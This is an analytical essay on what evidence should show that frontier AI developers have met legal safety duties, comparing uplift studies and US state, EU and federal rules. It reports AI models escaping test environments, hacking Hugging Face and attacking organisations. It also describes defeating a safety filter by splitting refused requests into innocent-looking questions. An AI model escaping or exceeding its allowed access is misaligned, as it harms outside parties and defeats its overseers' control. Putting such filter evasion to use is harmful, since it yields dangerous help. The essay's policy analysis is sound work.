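# What evidence should satisfy a frontier AI safety requirement

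## From a safety requirement to a finding that it has been met

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The best known are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train them, and laws usually identify these companies by how much computing power they use for training and how much money they earn. The abilities that help a chemist or a programmer could also help someone build a weapon. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the European Union's AI Act therefore now require frontier developers to assess and manage the gravest risks from their models. Such a binding duty is a safety requirement. Both laws mostly leave open what evidence would show that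 a company has met it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) found the same gap in American standards and guidance, where regulators explain why evaluation is necessary but not how to do it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or limiting who gets access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several kinds of evaluation. Automated question sets take days. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Human uplift studies compare people working with AI against people working without it, and can take weeks. The evidence these methods yield varies as much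 as the time they take, as the industry-run Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards off to measure what it can do, or with them on to measure whether the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies must run both kinds of test.

A frontier AI framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. California requires large developers to publish one. In practice, this applies to about five to eight companies, according to the think tank Brookings. In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer's claims are true or its practices meet a stated criterion. Auditing of frontier developers has barely begun. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send a model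 questions and read its answers.

### The chain from duty to consequence

A law that says "manage this risk" doesn't produce a finding of compliance by itself. People have to get from one to the other, and every safety requirement relies on the same chain:

1. A legal duty obliges the developer to do something about a risk.
2. Someone turns the duty into a specific claim about a particular model, one that could turn out to be false.
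3. Someone gathers evidence for or against the claim.
4. Someone judges whether the evidence is sufficient.
5. A consequence follows. The developer releases the model, or adds safeguards first, or the regulator opens an investigation.

Older industries such as nuclear power and aviation write much of this down in one document, the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Its parts are an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The paper's example objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year.

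They also distinguish a safety case from evidence of compliance. A developer that follows its own framework to the letter proves only that it kept to its plan, whereas a safety case must also justify the plan. For example, if the framework allows a model to be released because it scored below some danger threshold, the safety case must explain why models below that threshold are safe enough to release. This distinction is useful for reading any company's compliance statement.

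### One duty, two findings

Suppose a law required each frontier developer to manage the risk that its model materially helps a novice cause mass casualties. Before anyone could test a model against this requirement, they would have to decide who counts as a novice, which weapons to consider, and what to compare the model's help with, such as a search engine or another AI model that anyone can download. "Manage" is also ambiguous, because a developer might show either that its model can't give this help or that it could but safeguards stop it.

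Suppose two evaluators are given this job in the summer of 2025. Both are competent, and neither has a financial stake in the answer. They agree to look at biological weapons and to compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet, although the law specifies neither choice. They differ only on which task to set the novices.

One evaluator thinks laboratory work is what stops novices, and runs the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that summer and described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted hands-on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The rest could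 use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The evaluator reports that the models gave no material help, so the developer has met its duty and can carry on.

The other evaluator thinks that what novices lack is knowledge, and runs the study reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 57 novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. Four of the sets had scores from human experts, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. This evaluator reports a great deal of material help, so the developer has more to do before it can release the model.

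Differences between the models can't explain this, because both studies offered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or related Gemini models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible and makes the two sets of data consistent, but the two findings still conflict. The laboratory trial is the better guide if a lack of practical laboratory skill stops most would-be attackers, while the computer study is better if an attacker can recruit someone who has that skill. The duty doesn't specify which kind of attacker the legislature had in mind.

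Even the laboratory trial alone leaves room for disagreement. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences were statistically significant among all participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published reflections by one of the trial's senior authors, who reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, but cautions that trials like this may understate what people could do with AI once they had learned to use it well.

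Companies already have to make such findings. In November 2026 the American developer Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group had the higher average, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of the group's points. The company states that the study isn't statistically significant, then concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

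The trial can't support that. Everyone in it worked with AI, so it doesn't measure what either model adds to an internet search. Zeros for every participant might mean that the models are useless to novices, that five hours was too short, or that the marking was too strict to register partial help. Reflection AI does treat the trial as one of several inputs, and some of the others look more worrying. An evaluator of the second kind would start with the test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. Beam scored 61% on it, narrowly the highest of 13 open models, and a score of 31% is already better than the median expert's.

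The company's overall rating for Beam also uses a different test from the one in the invented duty. The company rates the biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means no material change compared with similar open-weight models. This baseline has a sensible rationale, since withholding one model achieves little if people can download an equivalent. But a model could earn the rating while helping novices a great deal, provided similar open-weight models helped them just as much.

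### What people disagree about

In disputes over cases like Beam, people often conflate four questions that a rule-maker has to settle separately: what the developer must achieve, what evidence counts, how much of it is enough, and who bears the burden of proof.

A law can specify an outcome precisely without saying what evidence would show that it has been met. Buhl and colleagues' illustration uses a one-in-ten-million objective, but no uplift study comes close to measuring an annual probability of catastrophe, so someone would have to say what evidence may replace that measurement. The opposite mistake is to prescribe the evidence without specifying the outcome. A developer required only to "conduct an uplift study" complies by completing the study, whatever it finds.

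The kind of evidence is also easy to confuse with the amount. Reflection AI and Hong and colleagues both ran trials with human participants, so a rule that accepted any human trial would treat 20 people writing plans for an afternoon the same as 153 people in a laboratory for eight weeks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues for asking which propositions a test establishes, and holds that the evaluator can calculate the answer given a harm rate, a sample size and a stated evidentiary standard. That seems right, but the calculation can't supply the standard. Somebody with the authority to do so has to decide how large a risk of error to accept when the subject is mass casualties, and that is a decision about values.

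The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose both evaluators accept the laboratory trial and agree that doubling a novice's chance of success would be "material", but the plausible range for the model's effect runs from slightly negative to well above a doubling. If the developer has to prove that the effect is smaller than a doubling, it has failed to do so. If the regulator instead has to prove that the effect is at least a doubling, it also fails, with the same data, method and threshold, and the developer is free to go ahead.

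Safety cases put the burden on the developer, and Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Reflection AI instead treats its trial's failure to find help as a finding that there is none. This mattered less when models were weaker. METR explains that companies could then help rule out the risk by pointing to biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on which models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. Their good scores don't prove danger, but the zeros in the Beam trial don't prove safety either.

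### The evaluation legitimacy gap

The invented duty has no agreed rules for any of this, and real duties have few. The evaluation legitimacy gap is the lack of an agreed rule on what evidence, and from whom, shows that a developer has met a legal duty to assess or reduce a risk. The phrase is descriptive and has no established author.

The "evals gap" described in Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) is a shortage of good tests, which is a different problem from deciding whether a safety requirement has been met. Apollo, which builds and runs safety evaluations, argued that rigorous safety statements could come to require more and better evaluations than exist. It said that existing tests covered only a few of the threats in any area, and that a small team could take months to build a single good suite. It therefore called for more money, people and research.

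More and better tests would help with the legitimacy gap but not close it. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran serious studies, but in the invented case nobody had said which kind of study would count. Apollo Research did warn, though, that with a shortage of tests, developers might question the legitimacy of the evaluations or even go to court once a result could delay a product worth billions.

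The European Union faced this problem early. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, observed that the AI Act required evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models while no standards existed "to promote their quality or legitimacy". They proposed four criteria for a good evaluation. Its results should be true within the test setting (internal validity) and carry over outside it (external validity). Others should be able to repeat it (reproducibility) and run it on their own systems (portability). The two evaluators disagree about external validity, since they could accept each other's numbers and still differ over what can be inferred from them about an attacker.

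Quality and legitimacy are separate requirements for a finding. The method must be sound, and others must have reason to accept the people behind it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly doesn't show that the method can support the claim. In drug regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance addresses this by calling for data showing that a testing procedure suits its purpose. A laboratory could administer and grade a virology quiz without error and still learn nothing about whether a novice could grow a virus.

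A sound method is also not enough if the company with the most to lose from a bad result controls the rest of the evaluation. Reflection AI hired outside specialists to build the marking scheme for its trial, which counts in its favour, but it still chose the comparison model, decided what the result meant and set the threshold for release. According to the AI Security Institute, outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for. But they depend on developers for access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

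The decision-maker also needs grounds for acceptance. An evaluator can report that AI multiplied novices' success by 1.4, but someone else usually has to decide whether that is "material", and a company that disagrees with the decision will want to know how the threshold was chosen. The obvious protection is to set the threshold before the results arrive. The AI Security Institute aimed to do this in its own testing by tying each danger threshold to a set of evaluations and defining in advance which results would exceed it. It described this as a longer-term ambition and judged the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

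## What current laws ask developers to show

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all impose safety requirements on frontier developers. The three state laws share most of their wording, and the European rules require more.

### The state template

The California Legislature's transparency act, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

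These companies must address "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

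The definition settles some of what the invented duty about novices left open. It sets a numerical threshold of fifty people, and it partly specifies what to compare the model against by excluding risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). An evaluator can therefore discount what a search engine would have found, but not what another AI model would have provided. Reflection AI's baseline for Beam was similar open-weight models, so it wouldn't fit this exclusion.

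Other words are also open to interpretation. "Material" has no specified measure, and "expert-level assistance" could mean that the model's answers are as good as an expert's or that they make the user as capable as an expert. Benchmark scores are evidence about the answers, whereas a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' is evidence about the user.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its review of both before release, its use of third parties, and the risks from using its models internally. The word "approaches" matters because the law sets no threshold of its own and doesn't say how far mitigations must reduce the risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins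 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), reads the clause on third parties as a policy commitment that the company describes for itself. A framework promising to consult outsiders "where appropriate" would probably satisfy it.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did under its framework. The law doesn't specify what a summary has to contain, so a company could leave out how many people took part in a trial or how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk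 from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

A large developer can incur a penalty for any of the following:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

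The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

Nothing on this list depends on whether the model is safe. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the bill's findings, where it said that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking "due care".

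### What New York and Illinois changed

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, addressed this by aligning the law with California's. They give companies a more familiar list of documents to produce but don't make it any clearer what evidence would be sufficient.

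New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten subjects, which gives the state better grounds than California has for rejecting a vague one. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with a general power to make rules implementing the law. The office may also consider requiring companies to report or publish more. It could plausibly make them disclose sample sizes and testing methods. It is less clear whether the office could declare a result insufficient, since a company's underlying duty is still to follow a framework that it writes itself.

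Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Each year a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". Earlier drafts of New York's act also required an audit, but the final act omits it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes.

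The section requires the framework and the transparency report, so on the natural reading the auditor checks whether the company did what it wrote down. But the same section bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking compliance with that ban would take a much more searching audit, because the auditor would have to ask whether a company's claim that its model is safe is true, or at least whether the company had reasonable grounds for it (the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith). Nobody will know which reading auditors adopt until 2028.

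### The European duties

The AI Act applies to more models. It has no revenue threshold, and it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms involved: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

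Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. The duty to mitigate requires providers to act on the risk itself, so a provider could follow its own framework perfectly and still be in breach.

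The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, turns Article 55 into practical commitments. A company that signs the Code writes a framework that sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, aiming for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four criteria that Paskov and colleagues proposed. It must normally also use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a proper search finds nobody qualified. The company sends the full results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the public may see only a summary.

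The Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (EU Reporter, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). It is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). A provider that hasn't signed has to demonstrate its compliance to the Commission by other adequate means, which the Act doesn't define.

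| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
| **What to assess** | Catastrophic risk, against the developer's own thresholds | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | Systemic risk, by state-of-the-art evaluation |
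| **What to publish** | Framework and transparency reports | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report | At most summaries; full reports go to the AI Office |
| **Main breaches** | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, departing from own framework | Same | Same, or having no audit | Failing any of the four duties, or obstructing the AI Office |
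| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026; models already on the market by August 2027 |

The burden of proof also differs. An American attorney general must bring a civil action and show a breach to obtain a penalty. The Commission can require a provider to produce the information needed to demonstrate compliance, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It must still establish a breach before it can impose a fine. An inconclusive study is therefore a bigger problem for a company under EU law than under California law.

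### Do the standards exist?

All these laws rely on outside standards. The state laws require a framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Illinois's auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The European equivalent is "state of the art". If Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is right that the three states have in effect created a national standard, then the obligations of developers across the United States depend on terms that no state has defined.

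The Illinois phrase comes from accounting, where "generally accepted auditing standards" are established rules for planning an audit of financial statements, gathering evidence and reporting the result. They work because auditors also have accounting rules to check the accounts against. According to anintent's blog post *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, testified that frontier model safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. NetChoice has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

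Auditors can use established practices to check whether a company kept to a published document, such as reading the records, interviewing staff and sampling some decisions. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits or SOC 2 reports (a common check on how service companies protect customers' data) might develop the expertise for this work in time. No comparable practices exist for judging whether an uplift study was good enough to support a release.

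Illinois mostly avoids this problem because its audit is about compliance. If a legislature kept the same phrase but extended the audit to safety, NetChoice's objection would become serious.

"Industry-consensus best practices" has a different weakness, because the regulated companies themselves form the consensus. California's framework duty covers only a handful of companies, and if they all did less testing, the standard for best practice would fall.

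"State of the art" is harder to evade, since Article 55 applies it to the evaluation itself. In the Code, the phrase means roughly the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. This prevents the whole industry from lowering its standards together and keeps the rule current as models outgrow old benchmarks. But it doesn't settle a dispute like the one between the two evaluators in 2025, because both of their studies were at the forefront.

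### Following the plan and being safe

Buhl and colleagues' distinction between keeping to a plan and justifying the plan now has legal consequences. Suppose a large developer's framework has three rules for biology. First, a model that outscores the median expert on a test of practical virology needs safeguards before release. Second, safeguards are adequate if the company's filter blocks at least 99% of a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous requests. Third, a committee must review both results before release.

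The company's new model outscores the experts, so the company switches on the filter, which blocks 994 of the 1,000 requests. The committee reviews the results, and two days later the company releases the model with a transparency report that gives the model's score and the filter's block rate. A compliance auditor reads the committee's minutes, reruns the 1,000 requests, gets the same result, and correctly reports that the company has substantially complied with its framework.

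A safety evaluator tests whether the safeguards stop a novice from getting the help the filter is meant to block. She takes 200 of the blocked requests and breaks each one into a series of innocent-looking questions. In 140 cases, she gets the dangerous instructions. The safeguards often fail against someone willing to rephrase a question, as a person trying to make a pathogen surely would be. The company followed its plan, but the plan didn't test whether people could get past the filter by rephrasing a request after it was refused.

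The company has probably done everything SB 53 requires. It defined a threshold, applied a mitigation, reviewed it and published an accurate summary. The ban on misleading statements is the provision closest to covering this case, but the figure of 994 is true. Even if the company had written that its safeguards "prevent misuse", it could argue that this belief was reasonable and held in good faith. That defence becomes much weaker if the company keeps making the claim after the evaluator has sent it her results.

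Illinois's auditor would reach the same answer as the compliance auditor, at least if the audit is read narrowly. The company would be in trouble sooner in Europe, where Article 55 requires adversarial testing and actual mitigation. A filter test would be hard to describe as state of the art if nobody tried to get around the filter.

There is still a decent case for the states' approach. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was uneven. A company used to be able to write a strict framework and quietly drop it when a competitor got ahead, but doing so now could cost it money and would certainly embarrass it. Publication also lets outsiders point out weak provisions, such as the 99% rule.

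If the state fines companies for departing from their frameworks but not for writing weak ones, a careful lawyer will recommend vague commitments. A promise of "safeguards proportionate to the risk" is much harder to break than a promise to block 99% of requests and let outsiders attack the filter for a month. New York's "in detail" requirement reduces this incentive, provided the new office enforces it.

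All three state laws also allow a developer to change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to accept the justification. Suppose the filter had blocked only 970 requests. Releasing the model would then have broken the 99% rule, but the company could have lowered the rule to 95%, released the model, and published its reasons within 30 days.

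### Europe at the end of 2026

Whether Article 55 catches cases like this depends on enforcement, which has only just begun. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, access a model to run its own evaluations, require mitigations, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. No state law gives its officials a comparable power over a model's release.

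The AI Office intends to use these powers sparingly. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, which are private discussions with providers, as the Office's "first tool of choice". These discussions may well improve practice inside the companies, but outsiders don't learn from them what evidence the Office accepted. The Office also has limited capacity. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

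The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55, and Mondaq lists independent external evaluations among the subjects. These requests are a good sign for anyone who wants the evidentiary terms to become more concrete, since the Office will have to decide whether the answers are good enough.

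The first hard case may concern events before a model's release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the year, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

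Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If the official's view prevails, the companies may have to show that they properly assessed the risk of an escape, and the Commission may have to say what a proper assessment would have involved.

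The state laws are clearer on this point in one respect, since they require a framework to cover risks from internal use. But their incident rules are narrow. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other qualifying incidents are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might not have to report an AI agent that broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone.

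### Federal approval without a published standard

The federal government has been more willing to intervene before a release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives agencies including the Treasury, the Department of War and the National Security Agency a more active role in dealing with AI risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The order led to a government review of new frontier models, which Latham & Watkins describes as voluntary. Under the review, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

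Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

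The public can see the consequence, which was that Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, but very little of what led to it. No published standard lets outsiders work out what claim the government was testing, what evidence would have satisfied it, or whether the models came back because of new test results, new safeguards or a negotiation. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

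Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is itself hazardous. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what kinds of evidence they consider and which side has to prove its case. If it doesn't, a developer preparing its next release has to guess what will be accepted, and outsiders can't check whether two companies with similar evidence got similar treatment.

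The secrecy also creates a practical problem under state law. Illinois's SB 315 allows developers to comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state's emergency management agency designates one that is substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. The agency can designate only a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and it cannot compare a review process with the Illinois requirements if the criteria are unpublished.

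## Why lawmakers leave the standard open, and who might fill it

The federal government reviews models in private, so outsiders can only guess why it hasn't said what evidence is enough. State legislators work in public, and the most instructive case is California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Until that summer, the bill would have created a body to write the missing standards.

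### How SB 813 lost its standards

In 2025, California Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote his bill so that the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would write its own plan for keeping risk acceptable, and the attorney general could not modify the plan, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. In one draft, certification gave a model's developer a defence to liability if someone sued over an injury. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

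By June 2026 the job of writing standards had moved to a new state commission with seven members. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 1 July, describes the two kinds of standard it would have written:

- A "minimum compliance standard" would set criteria for deciding whether a model met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of state law.
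- An "advanced safety standard" would set criteria for deciding whether a model substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practice and achieved "demonstrable outcomes".

The advanced standard had to cover whether safeguards were adequate and whether the level of risk was appropriate given the model's purpose, its foreseeable misuse, and the severity and likelihood of harm. Committee amendments also required the criteria to be "objective and clearly defined".

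A commission with those instructions could have required the company whose filter blocked 994 of 1,000 dangerous requests to run a test in which people rephrase whatever the filter refuses. But that test would probably have belonged in the advanced standard, which was voluntary. The minimum standard could only measure compliance with existing law, and SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own framework.

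Legislators then removed the commission and both standards. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside evaluators that the state recognises as competent and independent. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to identify existing standards, and must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

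The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the June version unless legislators amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards organisations convene thousands of experts over many years. It also complained that the bill didn't specify whether the standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks that everyone had to meet in practice, or formal conditions of compliance. The bill also didn't specify whether the commission had to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which gives the public notice of proposed regulations, a chance to comment and a route to court.

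The objection about expertise is strong against a commission responsible for all of AI but much weaker against one that covers only catastrophic risks from the handful of companies subject to SB 53, and legislators could have narrowed the commission's remit. The procedural objection was fair, but legislators could have addressed it with the working groups, additional staff and adoption through ordinary rulemaking that the committee's staff suggested. The enacted version removed everything the Chamber had criticised, though the Chamber's letter may not have been the cause.

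The industry's position is somewhat circular. The Chamber, the trade association TechNet and two other groups had earlier opposed AB 1405, a companion bill that created a register of AI auditors. They wrote that auditors must be "standards-based and standards-bound", and that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards. When SB 813 proposed that the state write standards, TechNet opposed it too, warning that California would add to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Each objection is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that nobody can require audits until standards exist and that the state shouldn't write them.

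### Young science

The most defensible reason for leaving the standard open is that nobody yet knows which test results predict a catastrophe. The laboratory trial and the computer study of novices suggested opposite conclusions, and legislators have little basis for choosing between them.

Anthropic made this argument in a 2024 passage that the Assembly committee quotes. The company expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement, but thought "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and wanted to learn from a prototype. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they do, so that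 later laws can rest on better evidence. This approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened.

The approach works only if the summaries that companies publish under SB 53 are informative. If five companies each report that their biology tests "did not indicate material uplift" without giving the number of participants or the comparison group, the Legislature will know little more in 2028 than it did in 2025. Lawmakers have good reason not to set a pass mark while the science is immature, but they should still require companies to report their sample sizes.

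Anthropic has since changed its position. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the model fell short of "high standards of safety". This would be a much stronger law than SB 53, but somebody would still have to define those standards. Under the policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay, an independent evaluator would review the developer's risk report for adequacy and rigour, which leaves much of the definition to the evaluator's judgement.

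### Fast-changing models

Even a good test may not last. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to think about when it is worth writing one down anyway. In Kaplow's terms, a rule gives the law its content before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves someone to supply the content afterwards. (This is a narrower use of "standard" than the usual one. A requirement to test at least 150 novices would be a rule in Kaplow's sense.)

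Rules cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to follow and enforce, because people have to work out what they mean each time. In simplified form, a rule is cheaper overall when

*n*(*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*

where *n* is the number of times people apply the law, *s* and *r* are the costs of applying the standard and the rule once, and *R* and *S* are the costs of writing the rule and the standard.

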